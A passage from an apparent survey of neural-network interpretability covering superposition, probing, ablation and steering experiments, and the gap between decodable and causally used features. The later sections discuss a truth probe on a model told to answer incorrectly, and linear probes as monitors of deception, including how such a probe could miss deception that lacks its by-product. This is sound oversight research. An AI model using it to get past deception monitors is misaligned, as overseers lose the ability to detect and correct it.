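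A model might store "athlete" as a union, with a separate neuron for each sport. If the athletes are split equally among five sports, each neuron has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. A probe on all five neurons has an F1 of 1.

A model is more likely to represent "living female footballer" by combining neurons for "living", "female" and "plays football". Suppose half the people in a dataset are alive, half are women and a fifth are footballers, and these attributes are independent. The football neuron fires for every living female footballer, but only a quarter of footballers are living women, so its F1 for the combined feature is 0.40. A probe that requires all three neurons to fire has an F1 of 1. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so such combinations are plausible.

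In superposition, each neuron responds to the feature and to many unrelated things. The unrelated things differ from neuron to neuron, so the neurons rarely fire together unless the feature is present.

| | When the feature is present | What else activates a neuron | Single neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Usually one neuron fires | Very little | High precision, low recall |
| Composition | All the neurons fire | Things that share one component, such as other footballers | High recall, low precision |
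| Superposition | All or most of the neurons fire | Unrelated things | High recall, low precision |

Checking which neurons fire together can identify a union, since each athlete should activate only one of the sport neurons. It can't distinguish a composition from superposition, so a researcher has to look at the false positives by labelling the suspected components and comparing each neuron's activations with those labels over a large body of text. If the football neuron fires on footballers and almost nothing else, the feature is probably a composition. If no reasonable label covers a neuron's activations, superposition is more likely. Deciding whether a label is reasonable takes some judgement. For example, "cutlery" covers a neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons, but no obvious label covers one that fires on dice and poetry.

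Even a clear result for one feature can't prove superposition, since neurons can respond to unrelated things even in a layer with enough neurons for all its features. Conclusive evidence requires finding more features than the layer has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues think models almost certainly combine neurons from several layers, which a probe on a single layer would miss.

### Precision, recall and the breadth of a feature

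High recall with low precision can mean that a neuron responds to something broader than the label, like the passive-verb neuron mentioned earlier, but superposition gives the same pattern. All the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision, and their extra activations had no common theme.

Relabelling a neuron can help check whether its apparent errors belong to a broader feature. Suppose a neuron fires on all 100 passive verbs in a sample and on 60 other tokens, so its precision for passive verbs is 0.63. If 55 of those 60 tokens are prepositions next to a passive verb, and the sample has 60 such prepositions in total, then the label "passive verb or adjacent preposition" gives a precision and recall of 0.97. The new label then needs testing on fresh text, because you can usually find some description that fits 60 tokens after seeing them.

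A neuron's effect on the output provides separate evidence. The unembedding matrix converts the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by this matrix shows which next tokens the neuron directly makes more likely. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lower-case ones, which makes sense before a new sentence. The lower-case tokens with the largest increases included "amazon" and "wordpress", so the neurons probably also help to write web addresses.

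Some exceptions are hard to classify. The neuron for French also fires on French names in English text, and many of the neurons for programming languages don't fire inside comments. Whether these count as errors depends on what "French" or "Python code" means. Ruling out rare exceptions is harder still, because it would mean searching billions of tokens for cases that a random sample is unlikely to contain.

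### The "social security" neurons

The 2023 survey's best evidence for superposition comes from two-word phrases. In the probing dataset, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that fired on "social security" but mostly not on either word in other combinations. Like the other phrase neurons, they also fired on unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than on "social security". The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens that Gurnee and colleagues observed.

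Adding helps because the three neurons rarely all fire on the same wrong phrase. If each neuron fires on 1% of other phrases, and the three do so independently, all three will fire on only one other phrase in a million. Two-word phrases are also unusually easy to store this way because only one can end at a given token, so the model never has to represent two at the same position.

This is strong evidence that the information is stored in a combination of unspecific neurons, but it doesn't show that later layers add up the same three neurons. The number three is somewhat arbitrary. For these phrases, the probe's loss kept falling as Gurnee and colleagues let it use more neurons, until extra neurons made no difference. They suggest that this point may indicate how many neurons the model uses.

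Reading only a neuron's strongest activations would have hidden all this. For example, for the neuron in the 70M model that fires on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", 16 of the 20 strongest activations over 10 billion tokens were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 would have described it as a neuron for a few German words.

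The weights provide indirect evidence of superposition. In a simplified model of how neurons could detect many phrases in superposition, the neurons need large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron off unless several inputs arrive together. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mostly in early layers, and concluded that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. Such weights could have other causes, so they are weaker evidence than the activations.

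### Ablation, erasure and steering

To test whether a model uses a feature it stores, researchers mostly change the activations in one of three ways, each of which can disturb more than the feature:

- **Ablation** switches off neurons or latents, usually by setting them to zero or to their average. To ablate an SAE latent, one subtracts its activation times its direction from the residual stream. This also removes everything else the neuron or latent responds to, and zero may be an unusual value for it in that context.
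- **Erasure** removes the component of the activations along a direction, which damages any other feature whose direction overlaps with it.
- **Steering** adds a multiple of a direction, so h becomes h + λv. If λ is large, the later layers receive activations unlike any they processed in training, and almost any direction may then change the output. The usual control is to steer with random directions of the same length.

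A forum post, *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, argues that researchers too often stop after steering. Steering tests whether a large enough push along a direction changes the behaviour (sufficiency), while projecting the direction out tests whether the behaviour depends on it (necessity). This distinction is useful, but the model may use several copies of the same information, and removing one leaves the others. The post therefore goes too far in saying that if removing the direction changes nothing, the model wasn't using it.

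An intervention should ideally remove all information about the feature (completeness) and change nothing else (specificity). Klein notes that methods tend to trade one off against the other. A null result is hard to interpret if the intervention was incomplete, as is a positive result if it wasn't specific. Researchers can test completeness by training a fresh probe on the altered activations, including those at later layers and other tokens. They can test specificity by measuring the effect on tasks that shouldn't depend on the feature.

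### Neurons for French and for facts

Gurnee and colleagues set the French neuron to zero at every token and measured the increase in loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. In the 70M model, the loss on French text rose by 8%. In the 6.9B model, setting one French neuron to zero raised it by only 0.2%. Loss on other kinds of text barely changed in either model. The effect was therefore fairly specific to French, which is good evidence that both models use these neurons.

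The two percentages don't show that French matters less in the larger model, because that model has about 43 times as many neurons and one neuron is a much smaller part of it. If the larger model had 43 French neurons and their effects added up, ablating all of them would raise the loss by about 8.5%. Nobody has shown that this is the case, but the result for one neuron can't rule it out.

These neurons may help distinguish between meanings of the same token. For example, one neuron in the 1B model fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. This would explain why ablating such a neuron affects predictions mainly in its own context.

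In contrast, ablating individual neurons that predicted facts about people had very little effect on the models' answers. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by prompting models with a few examples and asking for a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. They suggest that the model may have worked out the fact earlier, with the neuron merely responding to it, or that several neurons may serve the same function. Ablating a growing group of neurons together would help distinguish these explanations. If the answers stayed the same until most of the group was gone and then got much worse, redundancy would be the better explanation.

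Gurnee and colleagues also failed to find a neuron that detects false statements. A large probe eventually succeeded, but they suspect that even this probe detected something like confusion at an unexpected completion rather than falsehood. A good way to check would be to test it on false statements with likely completions, such as those in the lie-detector tests by von Klinski and colleagues. If the probe is responding to unexpected completions, it should miss these statements.

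### Properties a model encodes without needing them

Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues (2021) that tested whether models encode only what their task requires. They built training data in which every example had the same value for some linguistic property, such as tense. If all the sentences are in the past tense, tense can't help a model choose between answers. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained model's activations. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the property because its task required it.

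A feature can also be decodable while making up only a tiny part of the activations. *Beyond Decodability* used features to reconstruct activations, the reverse of the usual method. In a speech model tuned to recognise speakers, probes could decode speech sounds from the top layers, but those sounds contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. This suggests the information was left over from earlier processing, though even a small component can affect the output.

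"Amnesic probing", introduced by Elazar and colleagues (2021), tests more directly whether a model uses a feature. The researcher erases a property such as part of speech by repeatedly removing probe directions, then measures how much worse the model predicts words. Elazar and colleagues found that removing properties that probes decode accurately didn't necessarily make the predictions much worse, and concluded that probes don't always identify features the model uses.

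An earlier experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) had suggested the opposite. They trained a probe to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, then used its gradients to adjust the model's activations. This barely changed the model's performance on general text, but improved it on sentences designed to test agreement between subject and verb.

I don't think these results conflict. Agreement matters for only a small share of words, so an average over general text could hide a real effect. An ablation or erasure study should therefore include examples in which the right output depends on the feature. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes such a test, in which researchers altered BERT's encoding of relative clauses. The results suggested that BERT uses the boundaries of these clauses to choose the right verb form, as English grammar requires.

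Whether a model uses a feature can also depend on the task. According to *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), earlier experiments that changed a model's representation of syntax affected the output of ordinary BERT but not of a version trained to answer questions. Either the question-answering model didn't need syntax for its task, or the experiments missed other copies of the syntactic information.

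### Four concepts, good detectors and poor steering

Mueller and colleagues tested whether latents that detect concepts separately also control them separately. Most studies examine one concept at a time, which can't reveal whether changing it changes others. Mueller and colleagues generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each one for four concepts:

| Concept | Values |
|---|---|
| Voice | Active, passive |
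| Tense | Present, past |
| Sentiment | Positive, neutral, negative |
| Domain | News, science, fantasy, other |

They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. By repeating some training examples, they could also set how strongly two values, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated. They trained several kinds of SAE, along with ordinary probes, on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

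The first measure takes each concept value, finds the latent most correlated with it, and averages these correlations. Ordinary probes scored highest on this measure until the correlation in the training data reached 0.9, and their scores stayed steady up to about 0.5. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend supervised methods when the concepts are known in advance.

To see why the SAEs did worse, they measured disentanglement and completeness. A latent is disentangled if it helps to predict only one concept. If r_j is the share of its predictive importance that belongs to concept j, and there are m concepts, then

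disentanglement = 1 + Σ r_j log_m r_j.

Disentanglement is 1 when all of a latent's importance belongs to one concept and 0 when it is spread evenly over all of them. Completeness is high when a single latent carries most of the information about a concept. The SAEs had high disentanglement but low completeness, because most latents responded to one concept but each concept was split over many latents.

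These scores suggest that changing a concept's best latent should affect that concept and little else. Mueller and colleagues tested this by setting the latent to five times its highest activation in the training data. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed. Their score for each latent is

|change in the target value| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|.

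A latent that changed only its target would have an infinitely high score. These are the average scores for three kinds of SAE. The Top-K design keeps only the k largest latents active, and the shift SAE learns from the differences between pairs of sentences:

| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
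| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

Every average is below 1, so the unwanted changes typically added up to more than the intended one. The score somewhat exaggerates the problem because its denominator sums the changes in seven to nine other values. At a score of 0.29, each of those values changes on average by about 40% to 50% as much as the target, which is still a lot for latents that appeared to detect only one concept. Some latents scored much better, as high as 1.29. Correlated training data didn't consistently make steering worse, so it probably isn't the main cause of the unwanted changes.

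Mueller and colleagues also tested whether the latents interfered with each other. They steered two latents separately, added the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum predicted the joint effect almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. For example, if steering the latent for "past tense" raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 0.5 and steering the latent for "positive" raises them by 3, steering both raises them by about 3.5. The latents therefore don't interact, but each one still affects several concepts. So even if two features occupy separate parts of activation space, a researcher may not be able to control them separately.

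The experiment's main weakness is that it measures effects with probes instead of in generated text. Mueller and colleagues checked on ordinary activations that each probe detected its own concept and was at chance on the others. The probes may be less reliable when a latent is set to five times its normal maximum, so some of the apparent side effects could come from the probes themselves. Mueller and colleagues also chose the latents that best detected each concept, but they cite Arad and colleagues (2025), who found that the latents that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely different from those that control it in the output. If so, choosing latents by their effect on the output might work better. The study shows that good detection scores don't guarantee clean steering, but because it covers only four simple concepts and two small models, it doesn't show how often steering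 fails in practice.

### A truth probe and the latents behind the answer

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the latents that a truth probe depends on with those that affect the model's answers. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true or false. They then ranked 16,384 SAE latents in two ways:

1. By how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe's weights.
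2. By how strongly the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False" responded to a small change in the latent.

The top 200 latents in the two rankings had only 22 in common, though chance would give about two. Tiwari and colleagues then ablated latents that ranked highly in both lists, an equal number that ranked highly only for the probe, and an equal number chosen at random. The table shows how often the model's answer changed:

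| Experiment | High in both rankings | High only for the probe | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 13–27% | 6% | 1% |
| Average of five resamples | 10.5% | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| Ranked on one half of the data, tested on the other | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.0% |

The model kept answering "True" or "False", so the changes weren't just a sign of broken output. The ablations didn't make the model more honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and four changed the other way.

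The gap between 27% and 6% reported in the abstract is much smaller on the held-out half. Some gap is also expected, because Tiwari and colleagues chose the first group partly for its influence on the answer. The random group is a weak control, since most SAE latents are inactive at any given token and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. Random latents with similar activation strengths would have been a fairer comparison. The results do show that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which latents matter. But the latents specific to the probe may still matter, since ablating them changed several times as many answers as the random ablations did.

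Klein cites this study and *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) as work on whether a decodable direction drives behaviour. Two other studies suggest that the answer varies with the model and the kind of representation. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested relations such as the one between a category and its members. Linear methods could decode these relations in all four models, but the directions they found had only weak control over the predicted words in Qwen3 14B and considerably more in two Llama models. Comparing only the probe scores would have missed this difference.

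*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied small models trained on sequences of balanced brackets, where the correct computation is known. Probes could decode how deeply nested a bracket was, how far apart brackets were, and which open bracket had to close next. These signals affected the output to different degrees. Blocking attention showed that specific attention pathways mattered more than the geometry that could be decoded from the residual stream.

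### When steering does nothing

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked whether steering along a probe's direction becomes more effective as models grow and train. The experiment used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 from the earliest point, after 1,000 training steps. But steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training point. It made answers worse in four of the others, all early in training, and better in one. With a threshold of two standard deviations, about two of 48 results would count as effects by chance, so the five exceptions are weak evidence of an effect.

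Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it can influence the output. But the AUROC of the 12B model's own answers rose from 0.52 to 0.91 during training, so by the end the model must have been using some information about the right answer, even though steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect. The probe may have found a different direction from the one the model uses, and the steering may also have been too weak. The main measure used a step of fixed length, while the activations' typical size along the probe's direction grew by up to 57 times. Xun reports that stronger steering within the tested range made no difference, and compared each result with steering by the same length in random directions. That comparison can't rule out that the steps were too small in every direction.

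A probe can also detect something other than its label. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish three types of reasoning in Qwen3-14B, using a different benchmark for each type. The probes were 100% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed information about the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Steering with the probes' directions worked no better than steering with 20 random directions (p = 0.286). This null result is weak evidence about whether the model uses different types of reasoning, because the probes had detected the format of the questions.

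### Why redundancy makes null results weak

Suppose ten neurons each have an activation of 1 when a feature is present, and a later neuron fires if their total is at least 5. Ablating any one of the ten leaves a total of 9, so the later neuron still fires. It stops firing only when the researcher ablates at least six. Testing the ten neurons one at a time would therefore suggest that none of them matters, even though the later neuron depends entirely on the group.

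Information can also be duplicated across tokens. Attention may have copied a feature to other positions before the layer where the researcher erases it, and later layers can retrieve it from there. Sparse probes make this problem worse because they tend to leave out duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons and searching again. A researcher can repeat this until a new probe fails.

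A null result becomes more convincing if the researcher:

1. shows that a fresh probe can no longer decode the feature at that layer, at later layers or at other tokens;
2. applies the same method to a feature that is known to matter, to show that it can detect an effect;
3. tries several strengths, up to the point where unrelated tasks begin to suffer;
4. reports the largest effect that the data can't exclude. If none of 300 answers changes, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

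Few surveys could do all this for a hundred features, so it makes sense to test a small random sample of them properly. Choosing the features with the best probe scores would leave out those whose information is most spread out.

### Unused information and monitoring

A probe used to monitor a model, for example to flag answers that are probably wrong, can be valuable even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to nearly every question in one set of short logic problems. But a linear probe recovered the correct answers from its activations, with an AUROC of 1.00 on the original wording and 0.92 to 1.00 on equivalent versions. When the model answered an equivalent version differently from the original, copying late activations from the original run into the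 other run often restored the original answer.

*Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) found a smaller advantage on a harder task, judging how a piece of evidence bears on different causal questions. A classifier on Qwen2.5's activations got both questions right in 21 of 49 pairs. A classifier trained on the model's answer scores did so in eight pairs, while the best method that used those scores directly and the best text-only classifier each did so in four. The activations therefore contained information that didn't appear in the model's answers. But the activation classifier failed on more than half the pairs, so it wouldn't be a reliable monitor by itself.

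Whether the model uses the information matters more when a monitor must predict behaviour in new situations. If a probe detects a by-product of deception, a new kind of prompt could remove the by-product without making the model more honest. A probe that detects part of the process that produces the deceptive answer is less likely to fail this way. Developers who only need a monitor can skip ablation experiments, but they then have to test the monitor on behaviour from many different sources and retest it as the model and its uses change.
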